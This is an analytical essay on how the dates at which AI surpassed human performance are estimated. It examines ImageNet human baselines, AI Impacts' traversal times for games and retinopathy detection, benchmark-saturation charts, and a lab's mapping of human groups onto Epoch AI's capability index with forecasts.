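Like AI Impacts, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) says that the first method to surpass human performance appeared in 2015. It adds in a footnote that "human performance" means one person labelling images and doesn't represent a large population. The 2024 edition, which Karlsson quotes, repeats the date in its summary without that warning. The year is right for A1's score, but saying that AI passed one graduate student is a much weaker claim than saying it passed humans in general.

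### Smaller inconsistencies

AI Impacts gives AlexNet's error rate as 15.3% on its human-range page, but as 16.4% in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. The 15.3% comes from a version also trained on extra ImageNet photographs, and the 16.4% from one trained only on the contest's data. Both are lower than the median volunteer's error rate, so the crossing date is the same with either figure.

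**Validation and test scores.** A1 labelled test images, but the 4.49% that AI Impacts uses for ResNet is a single network's score on the validation images. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that the combination of networks that won the 2015 contest scored 3.57% on the test images.

The choice between validation and test images seems to have mattered little for the systems of that time. The combination in *Batch Normalization* had an error of 4.9% on the validation images and 4.82% on the test images. Combining networks made a bigger difference. The best single network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had an error of 5.71%, which doesn't beat A1. Someone dating when a single network, rather than a combination of six, passed A1 would have good reason to choose ResNet and December 2015. They should then use single networks for the lower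 crossing as well.

AI Impacts says AI took more than 14 years to reach the untrained level, counting from LeNet, an early image-recognition network, in 1998. ImageNet came out in 2009 and its first contest was in 2010, so there are no ImageNet scores for the first 12 of those years. The 14-year figure therefore describes image-recognition research in general. It doesn't affect the three-year traversal time, which begins in 2012.

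**Top-1 and top-5.** For progress after 2015, AI Impacts cites the Papers with Code leaderboard, which ranks systems mainly by top-1 accuracy, for which only the first guess counts. The best single network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had a top-5 error of 5.71% but a top-1 error of 21.59%. In 2020, the best top-1 accuracy was still just under 90%. Anyone who compared that with A1's top-5 score of 94.9% would wrongly conclude that AI hadn't yet caught up. Readers of the 2019 AI Index could make a similar mistake, because it puts top-5 scores in an appendix.

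### Testing people and models on better labels

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, ran a much larger comparison over about a year. They thought both usual metrics were flawed. Under top-1 accuracy, the answer "desk" is wrong if the official label is "laptop", even when the picture shows both. Top-5 accuracy is too lenient when categories are similar. ImageNet has five turtle categories, so a system that recognizes a turtle can name all five and be sure to include the correct one.

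Their alternative, multi-label accuracy, allows one guess and accepts any correct label. To find the correct labels, three of the researchers reviewed 182,597 predictions that 72 AI models made for 40,683 images. About half the images came from ImageNet's validation set and the rest from ImageNetV2, a newer set that another team collected by following the original procedure. In the validation set, 18.2% of the images had more than one correct label.

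Shankar and colleagues then tested five people, all co-authors of the paper. The five trained on 3,000 images, with extra practice on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, and wrote a guide to 431 of the categories. In the test, each person labelled 1,000 images from each set and could consult the guide and 100 example photographs per category. The median labeller took 36 hours. Afterwards the group reviewed the human answers in the same way as the models' answers, mixing the two to reduce bias.

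| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Labeler B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| Labeler C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| Labeler D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Labeler E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| ResNet-50, a smaller relative of the 2015 winner | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| FixRes, the best model tested | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% |

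By this measure, all five people were 3 to 9 points better than the AI systems of early 2015, when the claims of superhuman accuracy first appeared. That puts those systems at about 88% or 89%. The study also found that a typical model's multi-label accuracy was 7.4 points below its top-5 accuracy. Subtracting this from the 95.1% top-5 accuracy in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* gives a similar figure, 87.7%.

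Kaiming He and colleagues reported that their system had a lower top-5 error than A1, which is still true. They added that this didn't mean machines saw better than people in general. But the broader claim that AI passed trained people in 2015 at naming the objects in ImageNet photographs does not hold. With one guess per image and better labels, even the weakest of the five labelers was more accurate than the AI of that time.

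However, Shankar and colleagues used both a stricter metric and labelers with much more training than A1, who practised on 500 images and saw 13 examples per category. They didn't retest A1, so it is unclear how much of the reversal comes from the metric and how much from better-trained labelers.

Labelers A, B and C may also have had an advantage, because they had seen the test images when they reviewed the models' predictions, although they took a six-month break before training. D and E hadn't seen the images, and both scored higher than FixRes. D's lead was only two images in 1,000, which could easily be luck. E's lead was larger, and the researchers' statistical test gave a p-value of 0.037, so a gap that big would be fairly unlikely if the two were equally good. But E was the best of five people, which makes the result less impressive. The 9-point gap between E and the models of early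 2015 is far too large to be luck.

The date of the crossing also depends on which photographs people and models label. All five people scored about the same on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, which was meant to be equivalent, but the models did 5 to 8 points worse on ImageNetV2. In 2020 the best model, FixRes, had passed two of the five labelers on ImageNet, but on ImageNetV2 it was behind all five, even Labeler A.

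Karlsson argues that AI's success on ImageNet doesn't replicate, citing an earlier finding that models lose at least 11 points of top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes much of that drop to ImageNetV2 having more photographs with several correct labels. Consistent with this, Shankar and colleagues found a smaller drop when they accepted every correct label. The labeling explanation weakens Karlsson's argument but doesn't account for the whole drop.

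These results can't replace AI Impacts' traversal time, because Shankar and colleagues didn't test untrained people. They listed that as a question for future work.

### Later tests

By 2022 the best models had probably caught up with the best labeler. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that they exceeded 97% on the kind of multi-label test Shankar and colleagues used, compared with 97.3% for Labeler E. A panel of experts reviewed a top model's remaining mistakes and found that nearly half weren't mistakes, so its true accuracy was higher. Karlsson's claim that trained people still outperform AI on ImageNet was already out of date when he made it, at least for the original photographs. He has better support for his point that people and AI make different kinds of error, since human reviewers judged 40% of the models' mistakes to be obvious.

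If the 2022 date is right, AI passed A1 on the old metric about seven years before it matched E, the best-trained labeler, on the newer one. The comparison is rough because E labelled 1,000 images and the 2022 models may have been tested on a larger selection.

Other researchers have corrected ImageNet's labels without measuring how well people do on the full task. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) used five raters to judge each proposed label for the 50,000 validation images. It kept 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and discarded the other 3,163, which had no acceptable label. The raters only had to judge suggestions, which is much easier than choosing among 1,000 categories, so their answers aren't a human baseline.

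Estimates of how many labels are wrong also vary widely. Russakovsky and colleagues estimate about 0.3%, or five of A1's 1,500 images. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, estimates at least 6% for the validation set. Russakovsky and colleagues found wrong labels while inspecting mistakes by A1 and GoogLeNet, so they could have missed any that both had included in their five guesses. Even 0.3% is larger than the 0.16 percentage points by which AI first beat A1.

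There is still little human data for datasets that build on ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that are difficult for models to classify, have a wrong label. The human baseline for the images from outside ImageNet came from one volunteer, who labelled 200 of them.

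## How compilers of crossing times have relied on the databases

Compilers of crossing times have taken AI scores from Papers with Code and Epoch AI, but have had to find most of their human scores elsewhere. Three compilations cover several tasks each. AI Impacts has a page for each task, and relied on old books, Wikipedia and conversations far more than on any database. A chart that first appeared in a 2021 paper and later in TIME magazine shows how long AI takes to reach a single human level. A 2026 study by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab places several groups of people on a version of Epoch AI's capability scale.

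### AI Impacts' times for four games and a medical test

AI Impacts has estimated traversal times for five tasks besides ImageNet. None of the five pages uses any of the four databases:

| Task | Time given | Dates behind it | Where the machine levels came from | Where the human levels came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years | 1957 to 2006 | A graph in a 1999 book; the Swedish rating list | Elo ratings, via Wikipedia |
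| Go | More than 30 years | Before 1987 to 2017 | Informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go wiki; match results | Go ranks; the top-ranked player |
| English draughts | About 38 years, at least 33 | About 1956 to 1994 | Mostly Wikipedia | Opponents in exhibition games; the world champion |
| StarCraft | About 21 years | 1998 to 2018 | Private discussion with people who write StarCraft programs; a match by DeepMind's program | A new player; one strong professional |
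| Diabetic retinopathy | About 10 years | 1996 to 2016 | Medical papers | 14 eye doctors; no beginners |

Even for ImageNet, AI Impacts used Papers with Code only for progress after AI had passed the trained annotator.

The databases couldn't have supplied most of the crossing times for lower levels of human skill. EFF's chess table, for example, starts with a computer that was already much better than a beginner. AI Impacts and EFF also share two older sources, the Swedish list for chess and Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, from which AI Impacts took its early Go estimates. A match between the two databases may therefore confirm little.

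AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting date from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a program rated about 800 in 1957. Moravec doesn't appear to give a source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, which would make the crossing seven years longer. AI Impacts preferred Moravec's date because he seemed more reliable and because it wanted to avoid making the human range look too wide. The crossing ends in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902, higher than any person had reached by 2020.

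Much of the 49 years comes from using beginners as the lower level. AI Impacts quotes a rule of thumb that puts a beginner's rating at 800, an average player's at 1500 and a professional's at 2200. Starting at professional level instead would cut the time to about 13 years, based on the Swedish ratings in EFF's table. If Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov counts as the upper crossing, AI took 40 years from Moravec's date. AI Impacts didn't use the match because winning it doesn't show that Deep Blue would have had a higher rating than Kasparov.

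For Go, 1987 is only the latest possible date for programs passing beginners. The first Go program dates from 1968, so crossing the human range could have taken from 30 to 49 years. David Fotland, the programmer who supplied some of the early estimates, warned that the data were poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments.

The upper date for Go is better supported. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017. Three games can't establish who is stronger, but a version from that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. AI Impacts pointed out that the October version would be at least Ke Jie's equal if the May version could win just 11% of its games against him. Odds multiply under the Elo rating system, so if the May version's odds against Ke Jie were 11 to 89, and the October version's odds against the May version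 were 89 to 11, the October version would have even odds against Ke Jie.

The evidence for draughts is much weaker. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* describes its data as somewhat unreliable, because they come mostly from Wikipedia and the accounts there conflict. It dates beginner level to about 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed his program on television. It gives a minimum crossing time of 33 years, on the assumption that AI had passed beginners by 1961. But the game it cites for this, against a player who later became Connecticut champion, was in 1962, so the minimum should be 32 years. The upper date is 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. Those draws suggest that Chinook was close to the best human player, but not that it was better.

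AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives about 21 years for the crossing in this computer war game, although its start and end dates are only 20 years apart. The start date, 1998, rests on an impression among people who write StarCraft programs that it had been possible since then to write one that could beat a new player without cheating. The end date comes from a different game, the sequel StarCraft II, in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a professional who had finished around 13th in that year's championship series. The summary describes AlphaStar's level as "high professional", but the table by Korzekwa (2020) labels the same period "beginner to superhuman".

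It is also debatable whether AlphaStar won by playing better or by giving commands faster. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly agreed with critics who said the program won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person. A rule that limited it to human speed could put the upper crossing later.

The medical task is to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the eye, from photographs. It needs two scores. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that a doctor or program catches, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it correctly clears. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives these figures:

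| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 eye doctors | 82% | 95% |
| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| A program from 2007 | 86.2% | 76.8% |
| Google's program, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

Johnson's conclusion that AI took about ten years doesn't fit the dates, which are 20 years apart. The crossing is also uncertain. The 1996 program beat the doctors on sensitivity, and Google's program, at the setting shown, fell short of their average specificity. A program can usually gain specificity by flagging fewer eyes, at some cost in sensitivity, so a different setting might have beaten the doctors' average on both. The 2007 program scored lower than the 1996 one on both measures, probably because researchers tested them on different photographs. In any case, the period is not a traversal time, because it starts just below expert level and there is no beginner level to measure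 from.

A later project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, ran into the same lack of data. It began with a prompt from AI Impacts to find how long machines took to go from the worst performance to average human skill, and then to superhuman skill. Its author changed direction, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

### The argument about why AI took decades

Grace's data was part of the debate about the speed of AI progress before AI Impacts published most of these pages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued that the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with that between a mouse and a person. If so, AI should pass through the human range quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) contrasted this argument with Grace's finding that computers had taken decades to go from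 mediocre to brilliant human performance "in field after field".

Grace agreed that human brains are nearly identical compared with the range of possible brains, which suggests that little engineering work separates a weak human mind from a strong one. But she thought people could still differ a lot in performance, however hard it is to improve on the human brain. Slate Star Codex discussed one explanation, mutational load, which is the number of harmful mutations a person carries. Brains with the same design could then perform very differently, as cars of the same model do when some have faulty parts.

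AI Impacts' later pages support the claim of decades more strongly for games than for other tasks. Four of its six tasks are games, and of the other two, only ImageNet has a lower human level. AI took three years to cross the human range on ImageNet, compared with 49 years in chess. But the chess range runs from a beginner to the best player in history, while the ImageNet range runs from the median of five volunteers to one graduate student with some practice. This choice of endpoints must explain some of the difference, though six tasks are too few to show how much.

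### The chart that starts from a benchmark's first score

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) included a chart of AI's progress towards human performance on popular benchmarks. They wrote that AI used to take decades to pass estimates of human performance, but now routinely did so within a few years on newer datasets.

The Dynabench paper used its chart to show that fixed benchmarks become less useful as models improve, not that AI had become as capable as people. It warned that systems with superhuman scores still failed on simple examples. Leading models could score over 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but couldn't exceed 50% on later rounds of a test that people had written to fool earlier models. As a remedy, the paper proposed Dynabench, a website where people write questions that current models get wrong.

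Kiela and three others updated the chart in 2023 for Contextual AI, a language-model software company. They said Papers with Code had made it much easier to find results. They didn't say where each human score came from, and Papers with Code had no field for human scores.

Contextual AI takes the best score in the paper that introduced a benchmark as the starting point and sets it at −1, with human performance at 0. Another version of the chart runs from 0 to 100. If *s*₀ is the starting score, *h* the human score and *s* a later AI score, the height on the chart is

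*N* = 100 × (*s* − *s*₀) / (*h* − *s*₀).

This works for both accuracy and error rates, because the signs cancel when lower scores are better. Contextual AI's published formula instead divides *s* − *h* by the absolute difference between *s*₀ and *h*. For an error rate, that would put the starting point at +1, above the human level, so the compilers presumably converted error rates to accuracies first.

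Neither version has a place for a weak human level. If we add one ourselves, its position depends on how good AI already was when the benchmark appeared:

| Benchmark | First AI score | Weak human level | Strong human level | Weak level on the 0 to 100 chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 accuracy | 71.8% | 81% (median volunteer) | 94.9% (annotator A1) | 40 |
| MMLU | 48.9% | 34.5% (crowd workers) | 89.8% (estimate for experts) | −35 |

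ImageNet's line would start below the human range. AI took about four and a half years from the first contest in August 2010 to reach A1's score, but it was inside the range for only the last two years and four months. MMLU's line would start after AI had passed the crowd workers, so it would leave out part of the traversal. The chart's period can therefore be longer or shorter than the traversal time, and the chart doesn't show which.

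The starting score also affects how steep a line looks. Suppose people score 90% on two benchmarks and AI improves by ten percentage points a year on both. If the first AI score is 80% on one and 50% on the other, AI reaches the human level in one year on the first and four years on the second. A benchmark's makers can lengthen or shorten the wait by making the test harder or easier.

### Is AI passing people at an increasing rate?

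The chart reached a much wider audience through TIME. Henshall (2023) used it in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, under a heading that said AI was surpassing humans at new tasks at an increasing rate. The heading could mean that AI passes more human baselines each year, or that it takes less time to pass each one.

The number of crossings per year does not support the heading. Visual Capitalist's *AI vs. Humans*, a graphic with the same benchmarks, lists the years in which AI matched people on six skills. The graphic shows two crossings from 2015 to 2017, three from 2018 to 2020, and one from 2021 to 2023. It leaves out SuperGLUE, which AI had passed by the time the Dynabench paper appeared in April 2021, but adding it would raise the last period's total to two at most. These numbers are far too small to establish a trend in either direction.

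The time from a benchmark's launch to the crossing gives the heading more support:

| Benchmark | Launch | AI matched people, according to Visual Capitalist | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1998 | 2018 | 20 years |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 2010 | 2015 | 5 years |
| SQuAD (reading) | 2016 | 2018 | 2 years |
| GLUE (language) | 2018 | 2020 | 2 years |
| HellaSwag (predicting what happens next) | 2019 | 2023 | 4 years |

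As Kiela and colleagues said, AI reached the human baseline much faster on the newer benchmarks than on MNIST. But the times don't keep shrinking, since HellaSwag took longer than SQuAD or GLUE. Contextual AI itself noted that the lines for newer, harder benchmarks were slightly less steep. The 2020 date for GLUE also looks late, because the best AI score had passed Nangia and Bowman's human average by early July 2019.

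Comparing old and new benchmarks this way is also biased, because a recent benchmark can only appear among the crossings if AI passed it quickly. Suppose researchers publish two benchmarks every year, and AI always takes two years to reach the human level on one and ten on the other. By the end of 2023, AI would have passed both benchmarks from every year up to 2013, in six years on average. Of those published from 2014 to 2021, it would have passed only the easier ones, each in two years. The average falls from six years to two, although AI's progress hasn't changed.

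A growing supply of benchmarks can also make AI seem to be improving faster when crossings are counted by year. If researchers create twice as many tests, AI can pass twice as many human baselines a year without improving any faster. Ott and colleagues found that the number of benchmarks in the Papers with Code data began to rise only in 2013.

The heading matters less to the article than its position suggests, because Henshall based his forecast mainly on other evidence. He argued that companies would keep spending more on computing power, find enough data and improve their algorithms, so AI would keep advancing quickly for at least a few years. That forecast held up well. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the most recent two years it studied as in the two years before, and it dated the change to April 2024. AI progress did speed up,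 at least on this index, but eight months after the article, too late to appear in its chart.

Other versions of the chart give the benchmarks broader names. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* covers 12 benchmarks from 1998 to 2023. It labels ImageNet "Image recognition", HellaSwag "Predictive reasoning" and a set of hard language-model tasks "Complex reasoning". These labels make the chart easier to read, but they can make a comparison with one graduate student look like a claim about human image recognition in general. The data were last updated in April 2024, so the chart can't show any crossings after 2023.

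In *ImageNet* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), Our World in Data also reused one of the databases more directly, by adapting a Papers with Code chart of the top-performing systems.

### Placing groups of people on Epoch AI's scale

Epoch AI's index has no human levels, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to supply them. It started with the data and formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, entered groups of people as if they were AI models, and used the formula to estimate each group's capability from its benchmark scores.

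The groups range from crowd workers, whom the lab calls average humans, to elite performers. Skilled generalists are educated people working outside their own field, and domain experts are specialists with PhDs or professional experience. A committee's score is a group's majority vote or team result.

| Group | Capability | Human scores behind it | When AI passes it, according to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
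| Average human | 0.55 | 3, or 2 without TriviaQA | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 4 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 3 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 2 | No date given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 2 | October 2027 (forecast) |

By these dates, AI took two years and five months to go from the level of an average human to that of a domain expert. This is an attempt at a traversal time, with a lower and an upper human level on one scale. However, the lab got the dates by drawing a straight line through the scores of the top three models over time and finding where it met each human level, so they can differ from the release date of the first model to reach that level.

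The lab's dates also differ from those on individual benchmarks. AI had passed the crowd workers' score on MMLU by September 2020, more than two years before the lab's date for average humans. On GPQA Diamond, it passed the two expert scores in September and December 2024, five to eight months before the lab's date for domain experts. The lab's dates average over several tests, so they needn't match the date for any one test, but with so few human scores, a single test can have a large effect.

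### The eight benchmarks that the lab removed

The lab's ranking looks sensible partly because the lab left out eight of the original 38 benchmarks: ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande. It considered these tests easy for people but hard for AI. TriviaQA's status is unclear, because the lab lists it as removed but also includes its human score among those for the main analysis.

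With all the benchmarks included, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. This happened because average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests, on which they did very well, while the other two groups had mostly taken hard science tests.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a common-sense test is fairly hard for AI, so its difficulty is 2, and a science test has a difficulty of 1.5, with a slope of 1 for both. If ordinary people score 95% on the common-sense test, their estimated capability is 2 + ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 4.9. If experts score 81% on the science test, theirs is 1.5 + ln(0.81 / 0.19), or about 3.0. The formula ranks ordinary people far above the experts, although the experts would probably also score 95% or more on the common-sense test.

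The lab tried filling some of the gaps with made-up scores. On tests where average humans had scored above 90%, it gave skilled generalists and experts 100%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average humans, but average humans still ranked higher than the lab thought they should. The lab blamed the lack of scores for average humans on hard tests.

Removing the eight benchmarks is reasonable for a study of technical and scientific skills, but it makes the dates unsuitable for broader claims. The lab removed many of the tests on which people had done best compared with AI. On SimpleBench, for example, Claude Fable, a 2026 model, was still only about level with ordinary people, so a date of December 2022 for passing the average human doesn't apply to that test. The lab acknowledged that one scale can't capture all these differences and said it was working on a version with several.

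A commenter on the study objected to the names of the groups, arguing that the claims couldn't be true in any ordinary sense "because the average human is still employable", as are generalists and experts. The commenter thought the study really showed that AI could do increasingly complex tasks, and that this was already clear from METR's work.

Laura Domenech, a research fellow at the lab, replied that matching experts on a benchmark doesn't mean AI can replace them at work, and that the study covers only technical and scientific benchmark skills. But she defended the comparison because experts had taken these tests and done worse than the leading models.

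Both are partly right. Employment is a poor test of the lab's narrower claim, since most jobs involve much more than answering exam questions. But the labels "average human" and "domain expert" suggest more than a few benchmark scores can support. Domenech's defence is also stronger for GPQA Diamond, which experts took, than for MMLU, whose expert score is an estimate and one of only three scores behind the domain expert level.

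### Checking the forecast for top performers

The lab forecast that AI would match top performers in October 2027, with a 95% confidence interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The strongest model in its data at the time was GPT-5, with a capability of 2.81. Newer models can be used to check the forecast, but their scores are on Epoch AI's public index, which uses different units from the lab's data.

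Models on both scales allow a rough conversion. The lab puts skilled generalists just below Claude 3 Opus, so that model is at about 1.54 on the lab's scale, and Epoch AI gives it 126.5. GPT-5 is at 2.81 and 150. A difference of 1.27 units therefore corresponds to 23.5 index points, or about 18.5 points per unit:

index value ≈ 150 + 18.5 × (*C* − 2.81),

where *C* is capability on the lab's scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro offers a test of the conversion. The lab puts it at 2.54, which converts to 145, and Epoch AI's values for its three versions run from 143.0 to 145.8.

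| Group | Approximate index value | First models near or above it in Epoch AI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled generalist | 126.5 | GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2); Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (126.5) |
| Domain expert | 145 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 (144.6); o3, April 2025 (147.1) |
| Committee of domain experts | 153 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (153.1); GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 (155.1) |
| Top performer | 182 | None; the highest is Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) |

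The date for domain experts is well supported, but the date for skilled generalists is less certain. GPT-4 scored only 0.3 points below Claude 3 Opus, and Epoch AI's margin of error for each score is several points. AI may therefore have reached the skilled generalist level in March 2023, 11 months before the lab's date. AI also seems to have passed the committee of experts by the end of 2025.

The forecast of an October 2027 crossing still matched the trend in the summer of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was about 19 points short of the top performers. At 14 points a year, AI would close that gap around the end of October 2027.

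Ho and colleagues' forecast nearly agrees with the lab's when both are converted to the public index. Theirs comes to about 192 by October 2028, and the lab's 182 in October 2027 would grow to about 196 by then at the current pace. The original figures seem to conflict, with Ho and colleagues expecting about 4.4 by October 2028 and the lab expecting 4.53 a year earlier, but they are in different units because the lab removed WinoGrande, which had set the zero and unit of the original scale.

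Both forecasts assume that progress continues in a straight line. The same kind of forecast made in April 2024 would have been badly wrong. The best model in Epoch AI's list was then at 127.6, and the index had been rising seven points a year, roughly half its later pace. At that rate, AI wouldn't have reached 182 until about the start of 2032.

The human level is an even weaker part of the forecast than the trend. The top performer level is based on two scores of 90%, one from the best GeoBench player and the other from the olympiad medallist who tried 20 MATH problems. AI had already passed the human level on MATH by the 2025 edition of the AI Index, so the high value of 4.53 probably comes mostly from GeoBench. GeoBench is a game about locating photographs, which makes it a poor basis for predicting when AI will match the best scientists and mathematicians.

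The lab's confidence interval doesn't account for error in the top performer level. If the true level is half a unit lower, the forecast crossing comes about eight months earlier, in early 2027. If it is a full unit lower, Claude Fable 5 had almost reached it in June 2026.
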